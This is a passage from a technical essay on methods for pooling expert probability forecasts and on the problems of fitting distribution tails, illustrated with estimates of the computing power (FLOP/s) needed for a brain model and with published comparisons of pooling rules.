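| Central 80% range | 10^13.6 to 10^21.8 | 10^14.3 to 10^19.5 | 10^13.3 to 10^16.7 |
| Chance that 10^17 FLOP/s is enough | 61% | 52% | 93% |
| Chance of needing more than 10^20 FLOP/s | 20% | 6% | 0.01% |
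| Belief that would justify it | One forecaster is right, and nobody knows which | Both forecasters are describing the same distribution, with random errors | Each forecaster has good evidence against the values they consider unlikely |

Howerton and colleagues tested the first two beliefs with simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Their four models differed in how fast the disease spread. In one version, they also differed in whether people lost their immunity, which produced two clusters of predictions for total cases. The linear pool kept both clusters, while the quantile average put its second peak in the gap between them. The linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

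The peak number of weekly cases hardly depended on immunity, so the models differed mainly in their estimates of one number, the rate of spread. For this peak, the quantile average did better on 54% of outcomes. When the true rate was the average of the models' rates, so that their differences were random error, it did better on 71%.

The disagreement between A and B, which is mostly about the level of detail, looks more like the disagreement about immunity. The quantile average peaks at 10^16.9 FLOP/s, and A gives less than a 1% chance to a requirement that high. Carlsmith gives 30% to the range from 10^15 to 10^17, so putting probability in the middle is not absurd. But Carlsmith reached that figure by studying the brain, and a combination rule should not produce a similar one merely because two other people disagree.

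The logarithmic pool is hard to justify here. It would make sense if A had strong evidence that a detailed simulation is unnecessary, but a range extrapolated from two brain regions is weak evidence of that.

### The overconfidence objection

The strongest critics of quantile averaging are researchers who weight experts by their scores on test questions. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that the variance of the quantile average is never higher than the average of the experts' variances, while the variance of the linear pool is never lower. For A and B, the quantile average has a variance of 4, the experts' variances average 5, and the linear pool has a variance of 10.76. The spread of the quantile average also does not depend on how far apart the experts' medians are. If B's median moved from 10^19.3 to 10^30, the SD would still be 2.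 For bell curves, the same is true of the logarithmic pool.

Cooke then tested the rule on 49 studies carried out since 2006, in which 530 experts gave percentiles for quantities from their own fields that had known answers. The quantile average was about twice as informative as the equally weighted linear pool, by a measure that rewards narrow distributions, but it was too often wrong. A statistical test checked whether the answers fell between the stated percentiles as often as they should. At the 5% level, the test rejected the quantile average in 28 studies and the linear pool in two. At the much stricter 0.1% level, it rejected the quantile average in 15 and the linear pool in one.

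The quantile average's medians were also less accurate than the linear pool's, with a typical (geometric mean) error of 63% of the true value, compared with 43%. The arithmetic mean error was about 1,472 times the true value for the quantile average and 3.8 times for the linear pool. A few enormous errors must explain the 1,472 figure, and averaging medians without taking logarithms could produce them whenever one expert is too high by several orders of magnitude. Averaging logarithms would reduce that problem, but it would not make the distributions wider.

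Defenders of quantile averaging can reply that the experts are partly at fault, since only 26% of those in Cooke's database passed the same test individually. If most forecasts are too narrow, a rule that keeps roughly their average width will also be too narrow. The reply is sound, but it helps only an analyst who knows that the forecasters are calibrated, and nobody knows this about forecasters of the computing power of brain models.

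Cooke also looked for warning signs that an analyst could check beforehand and found none that worked well. The number of experts and the narrowness of the most confident expert's forecasts correlated only weakly with how badly the quantile average did. In two of the studies, the experts had about the same average confidence and disagreed so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. The quantile average passed the test comfortably in one study and failed badly in the other, because the true values fell in different places relative to the experts' ranges.

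Cooke does recommend quantile averaging for interpolation. Suppose an expert gives distributions for how widely a pollutant will have spread 10 km and 20 km downwind, and an analyst needs one for 15 km. The uncertainty at 15 km should be between the uncertainties at the other two distances. A linear pool can be more uncertain than the forecast for 20 km, while the quantile average gives a reasonable answer. An analyst could also use quantile averaging to estimate the computing power needed for a brain model whose level of detail lies between two that an expert has judged.

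### Medians and slanted averages

One compromise is to take the median of the forecasters' cumulative probabilities at each value, instead of the average. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that, under certain conditions, taking the median of the forecasters' values at each percentile gives the same distribution. The analyst then doesn't have to choose between combining probabilities and combining quantiles, or between FLOP/s and its logarithm, because the same forecast is in the middle on either scale. When the experts are independent and calibrated, the median is also better calibrated than the linear pool.

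The median can differ from the average only when there are at least three forecasters. With A, B and Carlsmith, the median probability is A's 7% at 10^13 FLOP/s, then Carlsmith's 45% at 10^15, 75% at 10^17 and 95% at 10^21. For three forecasters, taking the median is the same as exterior trimming, so it also discards B's warning that the requirements may be very high.

Taylor and Meng propose angular averaging, a compromise between the linear pool and the quantile average that uses every forecast. On a graph of the cumulative curves, the linear pool averages points on the same vertical line, and the quantile average averages points on the same horizontal line. Angular averaging draws a line that slopes down to the right and averages the points where it crosses each curve. Moving the line across the graph traces out the combined curve. An angle of 0° from the horizontal gives the quantile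 average, and 90° gives the linear pool.

For A and B, the horizontal axis can run from 10^12.2 to 10^26.3 FLOP/s, which covers both forecasters' 1% and 99% quantiles. If it is drawn as long as the vertical axis, one downward-sloping 45° line crosses A's curve at about 10^18.4 FLOP/s, where the cumulative probability is almost 100%, and B's at about 10^21.6, where it is 78%. The midpoint of these crossings is at 10^20 FLOP/s and a cumulative probability of 89%, so the chance of needing more than 10^20 FLOP/s is about 11%, between the quantile average's 6% and the linear pool's 20%.

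The angular average has the same mean as the other two and a lower variance than the linear pool. If the forecasts are all single-peaked and symmetric, with the same shape and width, its variance rises steadily with the angle. An analyst with past data can choose the angle that would have scored best. Without data, Taylor and Meng suggest 45° as a simple default, or an angle that gives a chosen SD, such as the midpoint between the SDs of the two extremes. The result depends on the scale, because the method partly averages values.

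### Head-to-head tests

Several groups have compared the rules on forecasts with known outcomes. In the table below, lower scores are better, and scores can be compared only within a row. The influenza scores come from Shandross and colleagues and the rest from Taylor and Meng, who chose the angle using past data.

| Forecasts | Linear pool | Quantile average | Median | Angular average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
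| Weekly Covid deaths, US total | 949.1 | 897.3 | 914.1 | 903.3 |
| Weekly Covid deaths, average of 52 series | 52.6 | 55.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Weekly influenza hospitalizations, US states and territories | 34.4 | 39.5 | 37.7 | – |
| US survey, growth | 38.0 | 38.1 | – | 37.8 |
| US survey, inflation | 36.4 | 35.9 | – | 35.8 |
| European survey, growth | 80.4 | 81.4 | – | 80.4 |
| European survey, inflation | 66.9 | 67.9 | – | 66.9 |
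| European survey, unemployment | 22.6 | 23.2 | – | 22.8 |
| Electricity prices, three methods | 178.9 | 181.1 | – | 177.7 |

The economic surveys give only limited support to the 2013 conclusion of Lichtendahl and colleagues. Taylor and Meng used the same US survey with data through 2023, and added a similar survey from the European Central Bank. The quantile average did better than the linear pool on US inflation, by 1.4%, and worse on the other four series, by between 0.2% and 2.9%. These gaps are small, and the choice of rule matters much less here than it does for A and B, because the economists' forecasts are closer together.

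Differences are larger in epidemic forecasting. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams. The quantile average scored 5.5% better than the linear pool for the US total, but worse on average for the states, and 8.6% worse for the states with the most deaths. Angular averaging and the median both beat the linear pool overall. A linear pool that left out the forecasts with the highest and lowest means did better still, scoring 50.7 across the 52 series.

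The Hub started with quantile averaging. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* reports that it switched to the median in July 2020. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) supports that choice, because an equally weighted median performed well even though some teams' forecasts were occasionally out of line with the reported data and the best teams changed over time.

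For influenza, Shandross and colleagues combined forecasts from 42 models over two seasons. The linear pool's 95% ranges contained the true figure 96% of the time, compared with 81% for the median and 78% for the quantile average. Its 50% ranges were too wide, containing the true figure 57% of the time, while the median came closest to the target at 48%. The linear pool's advantage came largely from the 2022–2023 season, when many models missed an unusually timed and very large peak. In calmer periods, the narrower combinations did better.

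*Flusion* (2024), an influenza forecasting system, normally averaged its component models' quantiles. In the first week of the season, it also made forecasts with and without the latest reported figure and merged the two versions with a linear pool.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* cites studies in which the logarithmic pool performed very well on real data, but those studies pooled probabilities for yes-or-no questions. A forecaster answering such a question gives a single probability, so nobody has to extend a curve into tails that the forecaster never considered.

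In most of these tests, people or models with plenty of recent data forecast a few days, weeks or months ahead. The closest comparison to estimating a brain model's computing needs is probably the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which made long-range projections under different assumptions about the future. According to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, its organizers considered both rules and decided that their models represented different hypotheses about the world rather than noisy versions of one distribution. From the fourth round onwards, they used a linear pool that left out the highest and lowest values.

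## Weighting experts by tested accuracy, or having them confer

The rules in the last two sections combine A's and B's curves without testing either forecaster or letting them hear each other's reasons. Some researchers think an analyst should test the experts first and give more weight to those who do well. Others think the experts should talk to each other, because one of them may know something the rest do not.

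The best-known testing method is the classical model, developed since the 1980s by Roger Cooke, the critic of quantile averaging. Experts answer both the target questions and seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not know. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) used seed questions to weight eight experts' judgments about how steel moves through the US economy. One of their examples is the fraction of the country's pig iron that Indiana consumes in a given period.

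### How the classical model sets weights

For each seed question, an expert usually states a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile, which divide the possible values into four bins. A calibrated expert should find 5% of the true answers in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula that measures the mismatch. For N seed questions, with s_k the share of true answers in bin k and p_k the expected share,

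T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k).

T is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. It comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and a higher score is better.

The information score I measures how narrow the expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, then extends it by 10% at each end. If bin k takes up a share r_k of that range, the expert's information on the question is Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k), and I is the average over the seed questions. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the range scores zero. For quantities that span many orders of magnitude, the analyst can measure the range on a logarithmic scale.

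Each expert's weight in a linear pool is proportional to C × I, but experts whose C is below a cut-off get no weight. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries several values, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the one with the highest C × I. This can give a single expert all the weight, as happened in more than a third of the 33 panels listed in Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017).

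### An example with invented answers

Suppose A and B each answer ten seed questions, with the invented results below.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 4.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

For A, T is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.3 ln 0.67 + 0.3 ln 0.67 + 0.3 ln 6), or about 7.3, which gives a calibration score of 0.064. For B, T is about 1.5 and the score is 0.68. An expert whose ranges contained all ten answers, five on each side of the median, would score only 0.55, because 90% ranges should miss about one answer in ten.

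To calculate the information scores, suppose the forecasters' ranges on the seed questions have the same proportions as on the computing question, where A's 90% range covers 3.3 orders of magnitude and B's covers 9.9. A then scores 1.03 and B scores 0.10. Multiplying these by the calibration scores gives 0.066 for A and 0.071 for B, so A gets 48% of the weight and B gets 52%, because A's narrow ranges almost make up for A's poor calibration. The weighted pool gives a 21% chance that a brain model needs more than 10^20 FLOP/s, close to the 20% from equal weights.

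This result is fragile. If one more true answer had fallen just below A's 5% quantile instead of just above it, A would have a calibration score of 0.014 and a weight of 17%, and the combined probability of needing more than 10^20 FLOP/s would rise to 34%. With a cut-off of 0.05, A would lose all weight and the combined probability would be B's 41%.

Real weights can be just as unstable. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten seed questions about its frequency and diagnosis. One specialist got no weight, but would have had the largest weight, 45%, without the four questions whose answers were numbers of people per 100,000 instead of percentages.

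The calibration score also assumes that the seed questions are independent. If several are about chip prices, one unexpected shortage could make a good forecaster wrong on all of them. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the seed questions were related. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social science studies provided as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind helps only up to a point. If the correlation between them never falls below 0.25, they can't provide more information than about 15 independent questions, however many there are.

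The simplest correction is to use the effective number of questions in the formula for T. If A's and B's ten seeds counted as only six, A's calibration score would rise to 0.22 and B's to 0.83. A's weight would then be 73%, and the chance of needing more than 10^20 FLOP/s would fall to 11%.

### Whether weighting beats equal weights

Colson and Cooke found that weighted pools had a higher C × I than equally weighted ones in 32 of their 33 panels when scored on the same seed questions that set the weights. That is weak evidence, since the analyst chooses the cut-off to maximize this score. The target quantities would provide a better test, but their true values rarely become known. Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation, setting the weights with 80% of a panel's seed questions, testing the pool on the other 20%, and repeating this for every possible split. The weighted pool scored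 higher in 26 panels, and its score was typically 1.44 times that of the equally weighted pool.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 panels, the same ones on which Cooke later tested quantile averaging. Weighting did better in 42 of them, with a typical ratio of 1.63. The whole gain comes from narrower distributions, since equal weights had the better average calibration score on the test questions, 0.54 against 0.43 for weighted pools. A funder who mainly fears an unexpectedly high computing requirement might reasonably prefer the wider, equally weighted pool.

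Weighting also improves point estimates only modestly. The median of an equally weighted pool was typically about 13% further from the truth than the median of one weighted by accuracy, based on the error ratios that Cooke and colleagues report.

Earlier tests gave mixed results. Researchers left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and predicted the missing answer. Robert Clemen found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant gain in 28 panels but none when they expanded the set to 40.

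Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is biased against weighting. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and half the tosses come up heads. The two experts have done equally well, so the pool should give heads 50%. But if the analyst removes one tail and recalculates the weights from the other tosses, the expert who favours heads gets four times as much weight as the other, and the pool gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. If the analyst removes a head instead, the pool gives that head only a 32% chance.

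The 80% split has weaknesses too. With ten seed questions, it leaves only two for each test. Colson and Cooke proposed the split in the same paper that reports its results. However, weighting also won in most panels at every other split they tried, by smaller margins when fewer questions were used to set the weights. In a study of sea-level rise with 20 experts, eight received weight in at least one split, and seven of those received no weight in some splits and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights. Cooke also helped write both of the large studies, which measure the pools' performance by the classical model's own score.

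Williams and colleagues relay a more basic objection from Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who say that ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between calibrations would take 1,546 judgments. If they are right, the weights might mostly reflect luck.

Cooke and colleagues tested that possibility by shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per panel. If the differences between experts were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 panels, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

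Some experts are better than others, at least on questions from one field. But Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, found in 6,761 forecasts that performance varied more between questions than between experts. An expert's score therefore depends heavily on which seed questions the analyst chooses.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Weighting can't correct a misunderstanding or pass on a fact that only one expert knows. When the three specialists met to discuss the four questions on which one of them had done badly, their views moved closer together. Williams and colleagues suggest that the change from percentages to numbers per 100,000 may have caused the original difference, in which case the classical model had removed an expert because of a misreading.

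Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi, one of the earliest group procedures, in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, a facilitator sends everyone the group's anonymous answers, and the experts revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to dominate. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, reports that answers may converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate. Improvement seems to depend on experts seeing each other's reasons as well as their numbers.

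The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, brings the experts into a meeting. They practise on a simple problem, declare any interests and list the evidence they are using. Each then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group, which discusses why the answers differ. The group then agrees on one distribution, checks what it implies and adjusts it if necessary.

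People with strong opinions may never agree on one distribution, so SHELF asks them to describe what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion and seeing all the evidence. Expert A can keep believing that a coarse brain model is enough and still accept that such an observer would take Expert B's argument seriously.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts research the question and each give a first estimate alone. They then see everyone's estimates, discuss their reasons online or in person, and anonymously give a second estimate. The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus. IDEA doesn't prescribe a rule for combining them, so the analyst can weight the experts equally or use the classical model's weights.

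Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with the other approaches on their ten seed questions. They used two scoring rules that assess the whole distribution and a third that measures the squared error of its median.

| Score | Best single expert | Equal weights | Classical model | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (lower is better) | 40.2 | 37.3 | 36.3 | 34.9 |
| Quadratic (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
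| Squared error of the median (lower is better) | 24.7 | 26.6 | 14.7 | 18.8 |

SHELF did best on both scores for the whole distribution, but the test was small, with only three experts and ten questions. The group also answered each question after its members had answered it alone, so part of the gain could come from thinking about each question twice.

The evidence for IDEA comes from a four-year forecasting tournament in which 150 people gave probabilities for geopolitical events. Hanea and colleagues found that most participants became more accurate after discussion. People who commented more and shared more sources also tended to be more accurate. The study had no control group that revised its estimates without discussion, so here too the improvement may have come from having second thoughts rather than from the discussion.

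### When agreement makes the range too narrow

Sharing evidence should make experts more certain, but a group can also become more certain for bad reasons. Dong and colleagues list several, including dominant personalities, members who hide their real views, and people who fail to share what only they know. Williams and colleagues found that the SHELF distributions in their study tended to be narrower than the mathematical pools, which they say could reflect either a real gain in knowledge or overconfidence. The good scores in their study favour a real gain in knowledge.

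In the tournament, participants gave narrower ranges after discussion, but those with narrow ranges were hardly more accurate than those with wide ones. Participants who were more active in the discussion were not noticeably more confident. Hanea and colleagues suspect that participants narrowed their ranges because they had seen other people's, not because of the arguments they heard.

If A and B met to discuss the brain, they would soon discover that they were estimating the computing power for simulations with different levels of detail. That would be useful to know, but it would not settle how much detail is necessary. If they compromised just to end the discussion, they might agree on a curve like their quantile average, which gives a 6% chance of needing more than 10^20 FLOP/s.

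An impartial observer who heard no decisive argument would keep both possibilities open. If the observer gave A's kind of model a 70% chance of being detailed enough, the chance of needing more than 10^20 FLOP/s would be 30% of B's 41%, or about 12%. At 50%, it would be 20%, the same as in the linear pool. A facilitator could therefore ask the group what probability the observer would give each level of detail, and leave A's and B's curves unchanged.

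### Seed questions for a brain model

Testing A and B requires seed questions that are relevant to a quantity nobody has measured. Falconer and colleagues remark that the elicitation literature contains little about targets that produce almost no data. Their example is the chance that a company's new security system will fail, which experts have to judge from experience with other systems that may be only vaguely relevant.

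Seed questions were easier to find for the panels in the validation studies. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists the subjects of all 49 panels. They include volcanoes, invasive fish, sheep disease, air traffic control and food prices after Brexit, but none is about what an unbuilt technology will require.

Williams and colleagues cite guidance that good seed questions come from the same field as the target and concern future events, though such questions are harder to write. Cooke and colleagues recommend describing an experiment that would measure the target if it were practical, then looking for similar experiments with unpublished results. For a brain model, the ideal experiment would run simulations at increasing levels of detail until a simulation could perform the brain's tasks. An analyst could look for smaller versions of this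 experiment and ask, for example, how well a simple spiking model predicts recordings that a laboratory has not yet released, or how much computing power a team needed to reproduce the behaviour of one type of cell. Other seeds could cover the inputs to Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate, such as the number of synapses in a newly mapped piece of cortex.

Questions about chip prices are much easier to find, and their answers become known every year. But skill at answering them may not carry over to neuroscience, because forecasting chip prices is mostly a matter of extending a well-recorded trend, while estimating the brain's requirements involves choosing between rival models of how it works. The shuffling test shows that some experts do consistently better within a panel's own subject, but it doesn't compare their performance across subjects. Among the three specialists, even a change of units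 within one subject reversed the ranking.

Knowing how wide to make a range is one skill that might carry over. If A's 90% ranges for chip prices contained the true price only 60% of the time, an analyst would have some reason to widen A's curve for the brain too. But the analyst could not tell from that record whether the true requirement is closer to 10^14.5 or 10^19.3 FLOP/s.

Breaking the question into parts, as The Uncertain Future does, lets the analyst use each set of seed questions where it is relevant. Chip questions can set the experts' weights for the price of computing power and neuroscience questions their weights for the brain's requirements, so an engineer could count for more on hardware and a neuroscientist for more on the brain. The necessary level of detail, which causes most of the disagreement between A and B, would still have no close seed question, because nobody has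 yet found the answer for any brain like ours.

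## What goes wrong in the tails

The three combination rules turned the same two forecasts into chances of 20%, 6% and 0.01% that a brain model needs more than 10^20 FLOP/s. The results differ so much because the rules treat the forecasts' far tails differently. Experts usually state a median, two quartiles and perhaps a 10% and a 90% quantile. The probabilities further out come from the curve an analyst draws through those points.

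### The curve supplies the tail

Metaculus is a good example because it reports both the quartiles of its crowd's forecast and the probability the crowd puts outside a fixed range. Its question 2646 is about how much computing power it will take to reproduce what a human mind can do. In *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, Aguirre (2019) assumes that by 2075 somebody has built a full brain emulation, an AI that passes a strong Turing test, or a computer that matches human intelligence. The system must think at roughly human speed, and the answer will be a published estimate of its computing power that is accurate to within a factor of five. The question covers more than neuromorphic AI, and Aguirre wrote it more to gather estimates than to make a prediction.

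Around the end of 2024, the 122 forecasters had a combined median of 1.1×10^17 FLOP/s and quartiles of 3.6×10^14 and 3.1×10^19. They put 7.3% of the probability below 10^12 and 4.7% above 10^26, the two ends of the question's range. On the log scale, both quartiles are almost exactly the same distance from the median, about 2.5 orders of magnitude, so any symmetric curve can fit all three. The table compares four such curves. The logistic looks much like a bell curve but has heavier tails. The Laplace has a sharp peak and still heavier tails. The Cauchy's tail probability shrinks only in inverse proportion to the distance from the centre.

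| Curve fitted to the quartiles | Below 10^12 | Above 10^20 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.4% | 21% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| Logistic | 9.6% | 21% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Laplace | 12.1% | 22% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Cauchy | 14.5% | 22% | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| The crowd's own answer | 7.3% | – | 4.7% | – |

The choice of curve hardly matters at 10^20, but it changes the answer by a factor of 12 at 10^26 and about 300 at 10^30. None of the four curves fits the crowd's distribution in both tails. The crowd's upper tail is heavier than the Laplace curve's and its lower tail is lighter than the normal curve's, which an analyst could not have inferred from the quartiles alone.

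The numbers have been fairly stable. A snapshot from a couple of months earlier, with a Metaculus median of 1.6×10^17, gives almost the same tail probabilities for the normal, logistic and Cauchy curves. In 2025, Metaculus showed 127 forecasters and a median of 9.9×10^16, but not the quartiles needed to repeat the fits.

Asking an expert for more percentiles may still leave the tails uncertain. In *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, Gosling (2008) imagines an expert whose beliefs follow a normal distribution exactly and who states the median, the quartiles, and the 10% and 90% quantiles. Because people can't state these precisely, Gosling allows each probability to be off by 2.5 percentage points and each value by a twentieth of a standard deviation. Almost any symmetric, single-peaked distribution then fits the expert's answers, including a Cauchy, which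 has much heavier tails than a normal distribution.

Forecaster B's curve, for example, has a log10 mean of 19.3 and an SD of 3. A Cauchy curve with the same centre and quartiles 1.62 orders of magnitude either side passes within Gosling's margins at all five percentiles, so an interviewer who heard B's five answers could not tell which of the two curves B believed. Yet B's curve gives a 0.02% chance of needing more than 10^30 FLOP/s, and the Cauchy gives 4.8%.

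Analysts can also lose a tail that the forecaster stated. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examined a 2023 survey in which AI researchers each gave three points on a curve of when machines would reach some milestone. Earlier analysts had fitted gamma curves, which have only two adjustable parameters and so generally can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting method minimized squared gaps in probability, so a gap of five percentage points counted the same at 50% as at 99%. Near 99%, such a gap is a far bigger change of opinion. A penalty based on logarithms avoids the worst of these errors.

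But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that matched every stated point, the average over all respondents barely changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the survey's headline results concern probabilities between 20% and 80%, where curves tend to agree. The fitted tails caused serious problems only when averaging log odds. At nearly every date, many respondents' curves gave probabilities indistinguishable from 0 or 1, which forced the pooled probability to 0 or 1. Replacing extreme values with milder ones, such as 1% and 99%, made the calculation possible, but the result depended heavily on the limits chosen.

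### Why the mean is useless

An analyst who wants one number might take the mean of the distribution in FLOP/s. For B, the mean is 10^29.7, about 10^10.4 times the median. Half of it comes from outcomes above 10^40 FLOP/s, which lie 6.9 SDs above the median and have a probability of about one in 400 billion. In general, half the mean of a log-normal with an SD of s orders of magnitude comes from values more than 2.3s² orders of magnitude above the median, so doubling the forecaster's SD quadruples that distance.

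Nobody seriously has such outcomes in mind. At the minimum energy per operation in Carlsmith's limit method, a computer running at 10^40 FLOP/s would use about 3×10^19 watts, more than 150 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An SD of 3 is a sensible way to express doubt about a few orders of magnitude, but the formula for the bell curve then also assigns probability to these extreme values.

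Simulation won't reveal the problem. The largest of a million random draws from B's curve is typically around 10^33.8 FLOP/s, and values below that contribute only about 2% of the mean. The simulated average is therefore usually far too low, and it jumps whenever a run includes an unusually high draw. The problem is milder for forecaster A, where about 1% of the probability accounts for half of the mean.

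Pooling makes the problem worse, because the forecaster with the widest curve sets the combined mean. The equally weighted linear pool of A and B has a mean of 10^29.4, half of B's, and A's forecast has no visible effect on it. If 99 forecasters agreed with A and one agreed with B, the mean would still be 10^27.7. Raising B's SD from 3 to 3.5 would multiply B's mean by more than 5,000 without moving the median. With a heavier-tailed curve, the mean may not exist. The mean for the Metaculus crowd is about 10^32.4 FLOP/s under the normal fit and infinite under the other three fits.

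In the AI survey, some researchers gave the number of years until a 50% chance of "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 70 years, and their mean was 784,000. Since 85% of them answered 200 years or less, the other 15% must have averaged more than five million years. For the similar milestone of machines doing every task better and more cheaply, the median was 20 years and the mean 1,310. Adamczewski concludes that averaging the years would put any given probability "essentially infinitely many years away".

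Funders can't spend more than they have, so they need to know the chance that their budget will be enough, rather than the expected (mean) cost. For a funder who can afford 10^20 FLOP/s, that chance is the same whether the worst outcomes lie at 10^27 or 10^40 FLOP/s.

### Widening a curve changes the forecast

The Uncertain Future tells users worried about overconfidence to "just widen your distributions". Widening a distribution changes every cumulative probability except the one at the median, and it can make a forecast more dramatic even though it seems like a way of claiming less.

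Suppose today's best hardware is two orders of magnitude short of the median requirement and doubles in speed every eighteen months, which is a factor of ten every five years. The next table shows what happens when the forecaster keeps the median and raises the SD.

| SD, in orders of magnitude | Chance that today's hardware is enough | Chance that it is enough in 20 years | When the chance reaches 10% | When it reaches 90% |
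|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 98% | in 4 years | in 16 years |
| 2 | 16% | 84% | 3 years ago | in 23 years |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 9 years ago | in 29 years |

The even-odds date is ten years away in every row, but widening the forecast to sound less sure raises the chance that the hardware already exists from 2% to 25%. The wider forecast would be far more alarming to someone worried about AI arriving early, and less reassuring about the next twenty years to someone planning to buy a computer for brain models. So neither the wide curve nor the narrow one is the cautious choice in general.

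Overconfidence is often lopsided too. A forecaster may have good reasons to think that a brain model can't run on very little computing power, but only weak reasons to rule out very large requirements. Two half-curves joined at the median can express this. If the SD stays at 1 below the median but increases from 1 to 3 above it, the chance that today's hardware is enough stays at 2%, while the chance of needing more than a thousand times the median rises from 0.1% to 16%. Widening both sides equally would also raise the chance that today's hardware is enough, despite the forecaster's good reasons for thinking it low.

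The Uncertain Future also advises users to state what they believe instead of hedging with conservative estimates, and to be cautious in what they do. If one scenario matters more than the others, the decision-maker should give it more weight when choosing an action, without pretending that it is more likely.

### The chance that no computer is enough

A forecaster may think that no amount of computing power would make neuromorphic AI work, perhaps because the brain relies on something that software can't copy. A curve over FLOP/s can't represent this belief, so The Uncertain Future gives it a separate input, P1. Question 2646 instead assumes success by 2075, so the 4.7% that the crowd puts above 10^26 is the probability of a very large requirement and excludes the possibility that no amount would be enough.

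Leaving "never" inside the curve distorts both ends. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that no amount of computing power would be enough and otherwise agrees with B. If an interviewer asks for quartiles without saying whether to assume success, the forecaster might count "never" as an infinitely large requirement and give 10^17.8 and 10^23.9. An analyst who fits a log-normal to those quartiles gets a mean of 20.9 and an SD of 4.5 in log10 units. That curve gives about a 2% chance that 10^30 FLOP/s would not be enough, when the forecaster's real figure is just over 20%. It also gives nearly a 10% chance that 10^15 would be enough, against a real figure of 6%, because the analyst stretched the curve to reach the high upper quartile. A forecaster who put more than 25% on "never" would have no finite upper quartile.

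Some of the five-million-year answers in the AI survey may have come from people who meant "never" but could enter only a number. When the survey asked other researchers for the chance of full automation within 50 years, at least 15% answered zero.

Keeping the two questions apart also affects pooling. If A gives "never" a 5% chance and B gives it 35%, their equally weighted linear pool gives it 20%. A contributes more of the remaining 80%, because A gives success a 95% chance and B gives it 65%. The pooled curve for the case where success is possible should therefore give A 59% of the weight and B 41%. On that curve, the chance of needing more than 10^20 FLOP/s is 17%. Averaging the two curves equally and then multiplying by 80% would give B too much influence.

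### What scores can measure

If tails are so easy to get wrong, the natural remedy is to grade them. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating exactly what they believe. Two proper rules are standard for whole distributions, and both appeared in the earlier tests of pooling. For a forecaster with density curve f and a true value y, the logarithmic score is

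log score = ln f(y).

Higher is better. For a forecaster with cumulative curve F, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. In this form, lower is better. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, give an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. It is the average distance between the truth and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws.

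The table gives both scores for A and B, calculated on the log10 scale.

| True requirement | Log score, A | Log score, B | CRPS, A | CRPS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | −1.0 | −3.0 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
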